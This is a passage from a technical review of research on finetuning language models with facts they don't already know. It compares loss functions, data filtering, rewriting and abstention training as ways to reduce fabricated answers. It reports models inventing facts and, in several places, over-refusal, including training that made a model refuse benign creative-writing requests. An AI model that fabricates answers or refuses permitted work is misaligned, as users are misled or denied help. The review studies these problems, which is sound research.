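Li and colleagues suggest choosing the loss by how well pretraining covered the task, using the target probabilities as a guide. Their average can mislead when the data contain many facts. For example, an answer might have 18 tokens of ordinary phrasing, each with probability 0.9, and two tokens that state an unknown fact, each with probability 0.01. The average is 0.81, the same as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, so a developer following the guide would choose the linear loss. The two factual tokens supply 52% of the total weight under log loss but only 1.2% under the linear loss. The linear loss would therefore suit a developer who wants to teach a style of answering without changing the model's knowledge, but not one who wants to teach a product catalogue, because the model would learn the phrasing and not the facts about the products.

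The trial closest to a test of facts used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With correct labels, Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% accuracy with log loss and 86.2% with the linear loss. After Li and colleagues corrupted some of the training labels, accuracy fell to 27.2% with log loss and 85.0% with the linear loss. The log loss result is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which is puzzling because they describe the added noise as small. A small share of random errors should leave the correct answer the most common one for any kind of question. The trial also tested resistance to false labels, so it does not directly address unknown targets, which are true.

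Their theoretical analysis also depends on false labels. It compares how fast each loss reduces the error rate at the start of finetuning. For a strong base model, the linear loss reduces it faster only if enough of the training labels are wrong. If every label is true, log loss is faster because its gradient points in the same direction and is larger. The analysis doesn't cover the main reason to discount unknown targets, which is that storing one fact can damage others.

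All these scores measure task accuracy. A model that invents a county for Benedict and one that says "I don't know" would both score zero on that question, so the results don't show whether the linear loss changes how often a model fabricates answers.

### Skipping the examples with the highest loss

Changing the loss to protect a text generator from unsupported facts is an idea that predates ChatGPT. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, studied models that write headlines for news articles. They checked 300 headlines from the training data by hand and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the text the model was given, such as the day of the week. The model had no way to know such a fact, even though the headline writer may well have known it. Headlines with missing facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for headlines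 that followed from the text.

Loss truncation first trains the model on all the data with log loss, because early losses carry little information. It then keeps a running estimate of the loss distribution and skips every example whose loss is above a chosen cutoff. Kang and Hashimoto skipped the 60% of examples with the highest loss, so they must have discarded many fully supported headlines.

Crowd workers rated how much of each headline's information the article contained. The truncated model averaged 3.79, headlines written by people 3.63, and a model trained with log loss 3.51 under its best decoding method. However, the truncated model generated many candidates for each article and chose one at random from the 10% with the lowest loss. The ratings don't separate the effect of this selection from the effect of the training.

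Flores and Cohan (2024) later found, in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, that the method's main assumption, that noisy examples have higher loss, often fails. They finetuned BART, a pretrained summarizer, on five datasets and counted an example as noisy if its target contained a name, number or date absent from the source. Before finetuning, noisy and clean examples had nearly the same loss. After one epoch, the average losses on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail were 0.134 for noisy examples and 0.112 for clean ones, and the distributions overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them.

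Truncation reduced the share of summaries with unsupported details from 69.3% to 42.7% on a set of medical abstracts, but only from 76.9% to 72.6% on BBC news. Flores and Cohan then computed the cutoff from the names, numbers and dates alone, since the loss on a whole example mostly reflects ordinary words. This reduced the medical rate to 20.6%, but the summaries also overlapped much less with the reference texts. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the rate was 61.3%, slightly worse than the 58.8% with ordinary truncation. Deleting training sentences with unsupported details reduced the rate on those articles to 32.0%.

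In the medical data, some target summaries also stated the date to which the evidence was current, though the source gave no date. The finetuned models learned to include this sentence and guessed at the date, filling in wrong ones.

### Limiting confidence in stated facts

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zheng and Song (2026) change the loss only where a response states a fact. They split each training response into small factual claims and mark the tokens that express them. Each sentence gets a risk score between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it is. If it directly depends on a riskier sentence, it takes that sentence's score instead. On the marked tokens, they multiply the penalty $-\log(1-p)$ by the risk score and a small constant, and add the result to the log loss. Here $p$ is the probability of the target token. The penalty moves probability from the target to the other tokens in proportion to the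 probabilities they already have.

The penalty applies only if the target is already the model's first choice and would remain so after losing a share of its probability equal to the risk score. An unknown target with probability 0.01 doesn't meet this condition, so it keeps the full weight of 0.99 that it has under log loss. PRISM therefore lets the model learn the fact and then limits its confidence. If a fifth of the tokens state facts, the risk score is 0.5 and the constant is 0.1 (the value the researchers preferred), the penalty balances the pull toward the target at a probability of 0.8. Oddly, a sentence with the maximum risk score of 1 never incurs the penalty, because its target would lose all its probability and couldn't remain the first choice.

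The researchers trained three base models on chat responses written by DeepSeek-V3 and averaged three factual tests.

| Base model | Ordinary SFT | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 72.9 |

The gain for Qwen3-4B is hard to distinguish from chance. With other values of the constant, its average ranged from 73.7 to 74.1. More importantly, the models were given five retrieved passages when answering the PopQA and TriviaQA questions, and the remaining test checks whether a text agrees with a supplied reference. These results show somewhat better use of given evidence, which may not carry over to questions answered from memory. The risk scores also describe the support for a sentence, so they would be the same for a model that knows a fact and one that doesn't.

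### Softer targets

Label smoothing spreads a small share $\beta$ of the target probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. With $\beta = 0.1$, training stops raising the target's probability once it reaches about 0.9. When that probability is 0.01, the gradient on the target's logit still has a magnitude of about 0.89, compared with 0.99 under log loss, so smoothing does little to keep a model from learning an unknown fact. Smoothing is mainly used to reduce overconfidence, which *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports is worse after instruction tuning in every language tested.

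Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU exam questions. Label smoothing during finetuning on a large instruction dataset reduced the gap for Llama 3 8B from 5.0 to 1.2 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 65.1% to 64.6%. For Gemma 2 2B, the gap fell from 34.1 points to 2.0. Smoothing helped less in some small models with large vocabularies, which have difficulty becoming very confident.

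Better calibration reduces fabrication only if the software uses the model's probabilities to decide when to withhold an answer. Otherwise the user still sees the most probable guess, stated without hedging.

Known facts may also contribute more to overconfidence than unknown ones. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3 8B on different mixtures of known and unknown OpenBookQA questions. With known questions, accuracy leveled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas with unknown questions the two rose together. They therefore smoothed only the low-loss targets and left the others unchanged, which is nearly the opposite of what a robust loss does. The calibration gap fell from 11.2 to 2.5 points, and accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Smoothing every target lowered accuracy because the model learned less from the unknown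 examples.

This counts somewhat against the conjecture that unknown targets teach a model to be confident without grounds. But most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where the correct answer is always among the options and a model can't invent a new one.

Distillation takes its soft targets from another model. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) added a second term to the log loss that moves the model's probabilities for each token towards those of a larger teacher. They finetuned three models on general instructions and asked them to summarize news. With the strongest weight on the teacher, the share of BBC summaries that an automatic checker found consistent with the article rose from 73.8% to 76.2% for Llama 2 7B, from 79.2% to 80.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76.0% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. These gains are close in size to the variation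 between runs, and a second measure of faithfulness fell for Llama 2.

Soft targets from a larger teacher may not help with questions answered from memory. The teacher may have learned where Benedict is and give Hubbard County a probability near 1. The soft target is then almost the same as the original hard label, and the smaller model still can't predict it. The softness reflects the teacher's uncertainty rather than the smaller model's, as in Gao's argument about a demonstrator who knows more than the imitator.

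### Two ways to hold a model to its earlier answers

Early-learning regularization and self-distillation avoid that mismatch by using a model's own earlier predictions. Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularization to stop a network from fitting doubtful labels, whereas Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation so that a model could fit new facts and still keep its old ones.

A simple case shows how the two differ. Suppose only two answers are possible: the target, with probability $x$, and a wrong answer of which the model was previously certain. The agreement between the current prediction and the earlier one is then $1-x$, and the loss with early-learning regularization is

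$$-\log x + \lambda\log\big(1-(1-x)\big) = (\lambda-1)\log x.$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, this loss keeps falling as $x$ approaches 0, so the model returns to its earlier answer and never fits the target. Under self-distillation, the target would instead reach a probability of about 63%, as calculated in the last section. This is because the distillation penalty lowers the target's score with a gradient of at most 0.5, while log loss raises an improbable target's score with a gradient of nearly 1.

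Early-learning regularization is much weaker when the model had no settled answer. If its earlier outputs were spread evenly over four wrong states, roughly as they were for Benedict, the same calculation shows that the regularizer can't stop the model from fitting the target completely unless $\lambda$ is greater than 4. The regularizer preserves confident early predictions, which makes it suitable for mislabeled photographs.

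When a target is true but the model doesn't know it, a confident earlier answer that disagrees with the target is wrong. Early-learning regularization would preserve that error, while self-distillation would let the correct answer replace it. Neither method provides examples of abstention, so neither trains a model that guessed before finetuning to stop guessing.

### Why a low probability isn't enough

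The most serious objection to robust losses is that they can't distinguish an unknown fact from a rare but learnable one. The weight $p^\alpha(1-p)$ depends only on $p$, and a target can be improbable even if the model has stored the fact, because recall is unreliable or the model assigns more probability to a different wording. A target can also be improbable because it is an early example of a pattern the model could learn. The targets in every figfont puzzle were improbable at first, yet after training with log loss, Qwen2.5-7B solved a third of the new puzzles.

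The linear loss could also weaken training on abstentions. A base model seldom writes "I don't know" after a question, so it may give those words a probability of 0.01. The loss would then discount the abstention as heavily as it discounts Hubbard County. If a developer adds abstentions to the data and also adopts a robust loss, the loss could undo much of the effect of the added abstentions.

Loss separates known from unknown examples less reliably on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. Wang and colleagues sorted training examples into known and unknown using a loss cutoff that they adjusted during training, then compared the labels with a classification based on SliCK. The two agreed on about 99% of multiple-choice questions but only 84% of open ones. On HotpotQA, a set of open questions, the cutoff marked 21% of the known examples as unknown and 9% of the unknown examples as known.

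It may help to begin with ordinary log loss, as Kang and Hashimoto did, and later discount only what is still improbable. As a model learns a pattern, all the examples that follow the pattern become more probable together, while an isolated fact stays improbable until the model memorizes it. Since PaLM 2 fitted unknown facts late, delaying the discount could plausibly reduce forgetting. It would do less to reduce fabrication, because the model can learn to guess during the initial period of log loss.

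Waiting also can't identify facts that are worth memorizing. Feldman argued that a learner who has seen a rare item once can't tell whether it will be useful again. The developer may know, and may also have evidence that the loss doesn't contain, such as a source text or the base model's answers to repeated questions. Flores and Cohan got their largest improvement on the CNN and Daily Mail articles by using such evidence, checking each training summary against its article.

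## Trials that match the training data to the model's knowledge

Developers commonly deal with noisy labels by discarding suspect examples or replacing their labels, as Flores and Cohan did when they deleted unsupported sentences. Discarding is simple when each example is a question with a short answer, as in the experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. It is harder with long answers, which usually mix facts within the model's knowledge with facts outside it.

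In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers mix known and unknown claims. They took 3,467 prompts with human responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, and had a language model split each response into short claims. The average response contained 18.5 claims, of which about 11.5 required knowledge. By their test, the base model Qwen 3 4B knew 79% of the claims that required knowledge. But about two thirds of the responses contained at least one unknown claim, so discarding those responses would have lost most of the data. Removing only the unknown claims kept 87% of all claims.

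### Replacing human answers with the model's own

One way to avoid unknown claims is to have the base model write the targets itself. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tried this on biographies with Llama-2 7B, measuring accuracy as the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The model's own biographies scored 39.1%, and those it wrote with retrieved documents scored 55.4%. Without retrieval, the model scored 37.9% after finetuning on its own biographies and 35.7% after finetuning on the ones written with retrieval.

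That gap is small for a test on 183 people. The gap was much larger in preference training, where a model learns to favor one response over another. Accuracy was 23.5% when the model learned to prefer the retrieval-based biographies to its own, and 41.6% when it learned to prefer its own more accurate biographies to its less accurate ones.

The log loss explains why a model's own answers change it so little. Suppose the model gives answer $a$ the probability $p(a)$, and the target $b$ is a random sample from the same distribution. The average slope with respect to the score of $a$ is then

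$$\sum_b p(b)\,\big(p(a) - \mathbb 1[a=b]\big) = p(a) - p(a) = 0.$$

Individual samples push the model in different directions, but their effects cancel on average, so such targets should neither add much to fabrication nor reduce it.

The full FLAME method covers general instructions and has a finetuning stage followed by a preference-training stage. To build the finetuning data, a model first sorts the instructions by whether they need a factual answer. For each factual instruction, such as "Please give me a brief history of coffee", the base model sees five similar instructions with human answers and writes ten responses, which replace the human one. The other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon, keep their human responses.

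With Llama-2 70B, finetuning on these data gave 49.5% accuracy on biographies, compared with 44.7% for finetuning on human answers alone. The average biography had 19.5 false claims instead of 26.8, and 19.9 correct ones instead of 21.1. Accuracy on a mixed set of knowledge-heavy instructions didn't improve (54.2%, compared with 54.4%). The base model scored 53.1% on biographies when shown five examples, so the new data undid only part of the loss from finetuning.

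The gain may depend on how good the base model's own answers are. When Becker and colleagues applied the finetuning stage of FLAME to the much smaller Qwen 3 4B, the model was slightly less accurate than when finetuned on the human answers. A small model's answers presumably contain more fabrications, which FLAME keeps as targets.

### Cutting doubtful claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers but removed the claims the model was least certain about. They had GPT-4o split each answer into claims, then used the base model's token probabilities to estimate its uncertainty about each one. They cut the most uncertain quarter and had GPT-4o join the remaining claims into a new answer. Becker and colleagues call this filter UNIT-cut. Its threshold is relative, so it removes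 a quarter of the claims even if the model knows nearly all of them.

The main dataset contained long human answers with many obscure details. As Wu and colleagues increased the portion they used from 10% to 100%, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on biographies fell from 56.5% to 50.2%. When they cut the uncertain claims, more data improved accuracy. All models trained for only three epochs. Unknown facts hardly affected PaLM 2 that early in training, but that experiment measured forgetting. A habit of stating unsupported details could form sooner, as the theory of label noise suggests.

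The uncertainty score predicts errors only weakly, though. In another version of the method, the model gave its full answer and then listed the claims it was unsure of. These lists separated true from false claims with a balanced accuracy of 50% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Even with the best possible threshold, the score reached only about 62%.

### Selecting familiar examples

*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NOVA, which selects whole training examples. The base model answers each instruction several times, and NOVA uses these answers to measure the model's familiarity with the example in two ways. The first measure is how similar the model's internal activations are across the answers. For the second, NOVA groups answers that imply each other, finds the group that best matches the target, and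 calculates the share of answers in that group, so the score is 0.8 if eight of ten answers belong to it. NOVA combines the two measures, averages the resulting rank with a rank for general quality, and keeps the top examples.

Finetuning Llama-3-8B on the best 5% of a dataset written by GPT-4 gave 50.5% accuracy on biographies, compared with 41.9% for the full dataset, and the biographies were no shorter. But other methods that selected 5% without considering familiarity reached about 47%, so more than half of the gain may have come from using less data or better data. This fits the decline that Ye and colleagues saw as they added training examples, even familiar ones.

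Familiarity still had its own effect. When Si and colleagues removed both familiarity measures and selected by quality alone, accuracy fell to 43.7%. When they selected by familiarity alone, accuracy rose to 55.6%, but the instruction-following score dropped from 64.6 to 48.6. A model evidently learns little about how to respond from the examples most familiar to it, which is also a weakness of small-loss selection.

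### Noise with the opposite meaning

Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, apply the theory of label noise to single tokens. They assume that each token in a response has a hidden label, 1 if the model should train on it and 0 if not. Ordinary SFT sets every label to 1, and the noise rate $\eta$ is the share of tokens for which this is wrong. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error after training on all $M$ tokens is at most

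$$\eta + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{M}}.$$

For a million tokens and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term is only 0.003, so more data of the same quality would barely lower the bound.

Pang and colleagues find the useful tokens by scoring each one as its log loss under the base model minus its log loss under a better reference model. They train only on the highest-scoring tokens. The discarded tokens are mostly common phrases that the model already learned in pretraining. "Noise" here therefore covers much of what the model knows, whereas in the argument about fabrication it means what the model doesn't know.

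Whether the method keeps an unknown fact depends on the reference model. Suppose the base model gives "Hubbard County" a probability of 0.001. If the reference is a larger model that gives it 0.9, the score is about $6.9 - 0.1 = 6.8$, and the token is among the first that the method keeps. If the reference also gives it about 0.001, the score is near zero and the method discards the token. Pang and colleagues also describe a version where the reference is the base model finetuned on earlier parts of the dataset. Those parts usually don't contain the fact, so this version should favor patterns that carry over between examples. Token cleaning could thus increase or reduce training on unknown facts, and its good results on general tasks don't show which happened.

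### Asking the model about each claim

Recall Rewrite, the main method that Becker and colleagues propose, tests directly whether the base model can produce a claim. GPT-5 mini splits the human answer into claims and marks those that require knowledge. For each marked claim it writes five questions, and the base model answers each question twice. GPT-5 mini then judges whether each answer implies the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated. Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of answers to question $j$ that imply and contradict the claim. The claim counts as known if

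$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2.$$

At least two questions must lead to the claim, in case one of them gives the answer away. Up to two may produce a contradiction, since some questions may be badly worded. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

One human answer correctly stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten answers from Qwen 3 4B gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. The method left the 85% figure out of the rewritten answer because the model could not reproduce it.

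The second condition also protects against lucky guesses, but less so for common answers. Take the unknown people from earlier sections, 30% of them born in the United States and 10% in each of seven other countries. Becker and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, so a model that knows only these shares would answer "the United States" 56% of the time. Suppose the answers are independent and every wrong country counts as a contradiction. Meeting the condition then requires two correct answers on at least three of the five questions, which happens by luck about 19% of the time for someone born in the United States and almost never for someone born elsewhere.

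The questions can also fail to test the intended fact. For the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596, nine of the ten answers gave the correct year, but answers to three questions named the wrong city, so the method removed the claim. About a fifth of the removed claims had no contradicting answer. Some of these failed because the judge was strict. For example, it rejected answers about "language models" as evidence for a claim about large language models.

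### Results on Qwen 3 4B

Becker and colleagues trained the same base model with each method, then asked each resulting model about 500 people with Wikipedia pages and 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu test. They also tried Evidence Rewrite, a variant of FLAME that keeps only the base model's claims that Wikipedia supports. The percentages in the table are shares of the claims the models made in the questions they answered.

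| Training targets | WildHalu claims supported (%) | Biography claims supported (%) | Supported biography claims | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 76.6 | 36.0 | 5,061 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0 | 34.0 | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT-cut | 81.2 | 45.1 | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1 | 42.3 | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 56.2 | 2,561 | 252 |

UNIT-cut provides the clearest evidence that removing doubtful claims from the training data reduces false statements. The model refused no more often than before and made as many supported claims about people, but the number of false claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100.

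Recall Rewrite reduced false claims about people to about 2,000, but it also halved the number of supported claims. The model refused to write half of the biographies, which raised the percentage of true claims by removing the hardest people from the count. On the 248 people whom both models described, 48.5% of claims were true after training on human answers and 56.3% after Recall Rewrite. So about 12 points of the 20-point gain came from refusals and 8 from better answers. On WildHalu, where the model refused 55 subjects, better answers accounted for about 5 points of the 7.6-point gain.

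Most of the refusals were sensible. The Recall Rewrite model refused to describe 252 people. The model trained on human answers described 248 of them, and for 224 of those, fewer than 40% of its claims were true. For example, it described the Danish archer Maja Jager as a Swedish singer. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe the blood thinner Lovenox, about which the other model had made 21 claims, all correct.

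The number of refusals in the training data had a large effect. The main version contained 302, but in a further test with only 100, the model refused 66 biographies and 43.9% of its claims about people were supported, a slightly smaller share than with UNIT-cut. Recall Rewrite's lead on biographies therefore seems to come more from teaching the model to refuse than from its more careful test of what the model knows.

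### Why half unknown was as bad as all unknown

A separate experiment varied the share of known claims but kept the number of prompts, answers (1,777) and refusals (302) fixed. Claims that required no knowledge were never removed.

| Known share of knowledge claims | Claims per answer in training | WildHalu claims supported (%) | Biography claims supported (%) | Biographies refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
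| 100% | 16.5 | 84.7 | 51.8 | 214 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 78.7 | 39.5 | 13 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 79.0 | 39.1 | 4 |

The step from 100% to 50% did damage, but the step from 50% to 0% made almost no difference, so harm did not rise in proportion to the noise rate.

This is partly because of how Becker and colleagues built the sets. For each answer, they kept as many claims as the required ratio allowed. If an answer had eight known claims and three unknown ones, the 50% version kept three of each, and the 0% version kept only the three unknown ones. In such answers, the share of unknown claims doubled but their number didn't change. The average length also fell, so the second step removed more known claims than it added unknown ones.

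The refusals may matter more. When the training answers contain only known claims, the model can learn to refuse when it doesn't know something. When the answers also state unknown facts, not knowing no longer predicts a refusal. Kang and colleagues' control model failed to learn when to abstain for the same reason, because its training data placed abstentions at random. The drop from 214 refused biographies to 13 shows that making half the claims unknown was enough to break the link between refusing and not knowing, and few refusals remained for a higher proportion to remove.

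The model trained on human answers doesn't fit a simple noise-rate account either. About 79% of the knowledge claims in its targets were known, yet only 36.0% of its claims about people were supported, compared with 39.1% for the model whose targets contained no known claims. Both models refused four biographies. The datasets differed in size and wording, but length is a likely cause, because a model that learns to write more will run out of known facts sooner. The human answers averaged 18.5 claims, compared with 12.6 for the other model's targets, and the model trained on them made about 14,000 claims about the 500 people, compared with 9,400.

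In the regression by Gekhman and colleagues, accuracy fell steadily as PaLM 2 fitted more unknown facts. That experiment measured forgetting, which could well build up fact by fact, but a model might need only a modest number of examples to learn a habit of answering when it doesn't know the answer. The scores from Becker and colleagues can't confirm this, because they count every false claim the same, whether or not the base model knew the truth.

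### Training on what the model believes

A claim can be familiar to a model and still be false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training on claims that are true with training on claims that a model seems to treat as true. The experiments used three already finetuned chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The targets came either from Wikipedia or from the models' own answers. One filter kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and the other kept those that a probe of the model's activations rated as true. All versions kept the same number of claims per answer. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on biographies.

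| Source of targets | Filter | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further finetuning | – | 29.6 |
| Wikipedia | None needed | 54.9 |
| Wikipedia | Probe | 66.9 |
| Model's own answers | Random | 53.4 |
| Model's own answers | Wikipedia | 69.5 |
| Model's own answers | Probe | 76.6 |

Cutting claims at random accounts for about half of the total improvement. It shortened the model's answers from 63 claims to about 12 and raised the share of requests the model declined from 1% to 28%. Shorter answers are more accurate even if nobody selects which claims to keep.

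Targets from Wikipedia did hardly better than a random selection from the model's own answers, many of which must have been false. The random selection did better in six of the nine combinations of three models and three subjects (biographies, plots and medical terms). This agrees with Ren and colleagues' finding that a false answer the model would already give can be a better target than a true one it would not.

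With the models' own answers, the probe led to higher accuracy than the Wikipedia filter in all nine cases, although one was nearly a tie, even though the training data it selected were less accurate. However, the claims that only the probe accepted tended to be shorter and less detailed than those that only the Wikipedia filter accepted, so the models may have learned to make vaguer statements, which are easier to get right.

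### Teaching the facts first

Removing unknown claims isn't the only way to match the data to the model. A developer can also teach the model the facts beforehand, so that the targets are no longer unknown. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, do this with two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's parameters, the first stage trains a knowledge adapter on many paraphrases of each fact:

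$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{know}}} \mathcal L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}};\ \text{facts}).$$

The second stage freezes that adapter and trains another on the task itself, such as writing biographies:

$$\min_{\Delta_{\text{skill}}} \mathcal L(\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}};\ \text{task}).$$

After training, the researchers remove the knowledge adapter and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$. The second adapter should have learned to write from whatever the model knows, without storing the facts or learning to invent them.

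For biographies, all the training data was about invented people. The researchers made several knowledge adapters, each with a different selection of facts about the same person, and trained the skill adapter to write only what the current knowledge adapter contained. Llama-3-8B then wrote biographies of real people with 45.3% accuracy, compared with 32.7% after ordinary finetuning on real biographies. Accuracy was 15.4% after finetuning on the same invented biographies without the first stage. FLAME scored 30.3%, again no better than ordinary finetuning.

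The difference between 45.3% and 15.4% is strong evidence that a target's effect depends on what the model already knows when it trains on that target. Both models trained on the same texts about the same nonexistent people. The true gap may be smaller, because the more accurate model made fewer claims per biography (16.0 versus 20.6) and the model without the first stage used training settings chosen for the full method. The method changes the model until it can predict the label, whereas a label-noise researcher would normally correct the label.

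Further tests on short questions support the explanation. Liu and colleagues gave the model a knowledge adapter stating that Mira Telka, an invented person, was an astrophysicist, then swapped it for one stating that she was an architect. Across many such questions, the model's answers matched the current adapter about 95% of the time. Without a knowledge adapter, the model correctly answered only 4% of questions about the invented facts in its training data, the same as a model that had never seen them. A model finetuned directly on those facts correctly answered 58%. Teaching the facts first therefore prevented the model from memorizing them in the second stage.

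### What the developer gives up

Most of these methods make a model less informative. With the probe filter, Mistral 7B dropped from 63 claims per biography to about 10, partly because the comparison required short targets. When Wu and colleagues cut uncertain claims, GPT-4o, which was told to ignore truthfulness, rated the model's answers as less helpful. For people whom both models described, Recall Rewrite reduced the average number of true claims from 14.7 to 10.3.

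Filtering also keeps the model from learning rare facts. After Recall Rewrite removes the statement that dark matter makes up 85% of matter, nothing in the training data corrects the model's figure of 27%. Like the linear loss, filtering is therefore unsuitable for teaching a model new facts, such as those in a product catalogue. Feldman's argument about rare items applies here too, since a single training example may be the only source for the answer to a later question.

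Errors in the rewriting can spread to other tasks. The rewriter refused 302 training prompts, including "Tell me a funny joke!", and in seven cases it refused although no claim had been removed. The finetuned model then refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, which accounts for its lower score on that test. It averaged 68.9% over four general tests, including coding and arithmetic, compared with 69.8% after training on human answers.

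Probing each claim takes a lot of computation. For fewer than 3,500 examples, GPT-5 mini processed 172.5 million input tokens and generated 22 million, at a cost of $44. The base model also generated about 115 short answers per example. At the same rate, a million examples would cost about $12,700, not counting the base model's computation. A developer who switches to another base model can reuse the claims and questions but has to repeat the answering, judging and rewriting.

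## Trials of abstention and reward-based training

Replacing unknown targets with "I don't know" gives the model examples of abstention, which filtering them out does not. In several trials, this replacement more than halved the number of wrong answers, but the models refused many questions they could have answered. Reward-based training has kept more of the correct answers, provided that something outside the model checks its facts.

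### Relabeling unknown facts

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of R-Tuning that replaces the true answer with a phrase such as "It is not known" if the model's only attempt at the question was wrong. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-7B finetuned this way answered 44.1% of the test questions and got 86.0% of those right. A model trained only on true answers answered every question and got 63.7% right.

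These two accuracies have different denominators. Out of all the test questions, the relabeled model got 37.9% right and 6.2% wrong, while the other model got 63.7% right and 36.3% wrong. Relabeling cut wrong answers by 30 percentage points and right answers by 26. It was based on one attempt per question, so the model could probably have answered many of the relabeled questions. Replacing the answer also discards a useful label, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues' main version of R-Tuning keeps it.

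Gekhman and colleagues ran the same kind of trial with their stricter SliCK test. They used the training set in which half the facts were unknown and changed the targets for the unknown facts to "I don't know". The resulting model was 61.8% accurate on the questions it answered, at both early stopping and convergence. The accuracy of the model trained on true answers fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% at convergence. The table converts these figures to shares of all test questions.

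| Target for unknown facts | End of training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answer | Convergence | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" | Convergence | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The relabeled model got fewer questions right at both points, so it is the better model only if wrong answers are penalized. At early stopping, it had 6.7 points fewer right answers and 34.6 points fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one.

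The abstentions were far from random, since random abstentions would have left accuracy on the remaining questions at 43%. If both models did equally well on the questions the relabeled model answered, the other model got only about 16% of the refused questions right.

Longer training also did less harm, probably because all the unknown facts now had the same target, so the model could fit them by learning one response instead of some 3,000 separate answers. The share of right answers still fell by 1.9 points between early stopping and convergence, compared with 4.2 points for the other model. Interference between similar names could explain this remaining loss too. The model's answer for a known place that resembles the relabeled ones would drift towards "I don't know", where previously it drifted towards a wrong country, so factual forgetting would appear as a refusal.

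### Weighting examples by how well the model knows them

A yes-or-no test of knowledge treats a fact the model recalls one time in five like one it always recalls. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) presents a graded alternative. Llama 3.2-3B answered each training question five times, with different solved examples in the prompt, and a larger model judged the answers. If a share $k$ of the five was right, the example's loss had the weight

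$$w = \frac{5k+1}{6},$$

which runs from one sixth to 1. When $k$ was zero, the target kept the true answer and added a special token meaning "I don't know".

Under log loss, an unknown target with probability 0.001 pulls ten times as hard as a known one with probability 0.9. With these weights, it pulls less than twice as hard (0.17 versus 0.1). Unlike the linear loss, the method also keeps a sixth of the weight on the abstention token, however improbable that token is.

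The method reduced over-refusal, the share of right answers that the model marked with the token. Compared with R-Tuning, the rate fell from 50.2% to 11.4% on general questions from HaluEval, from 75.3% to 21.6% on medical questions from MedQA, and from 44.4% to 3.7% on science questions from SciQ. Most of the improvement seems to come from the better test of knowledge, because the same method with equal weights had rates of 22.3%, 41.8% and 8.0%.

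The table shows the approximate percentages of all questions to which each model gave a right or wrong unmarked answer, calculated from the published rates.

| Questions | Ordinary SFT (right / wrong) | R-Tuning (right / wrong) | Knowledge-weighted (right / wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 31 / 69 | 15 / 7 | 26 / 31 |
| MedQA | 20 / 80 | 5 / 8 | 15 / 40 |
| SciQ | 63 / 37 | 36 / 9 | 60 / 29 |

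The newer knowledge-weighted model produced three to five times as many unmarked errors as R-Tuning. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, R-Tuning does better on HaluEval and MedQA, and the knowledge-weighted model does better on SciQ. Neither is better in general, because neither method sets a penalty for errors.

Training on the token also lowered accuracy somewhat. Averaged over the three datasets, Llama's accuracy was 38.0% with ordinary SFT, 37.0% with the full method and 39.2% with the weights alone. The model also still gives an answer when it adds the token, so a developer who wants it to abstain has to hide the answer. For example, when asked where a certain game show host was born, the model replied "Glasgow, Scotland", which was wrong, and then added the token.

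### Refusals that spread

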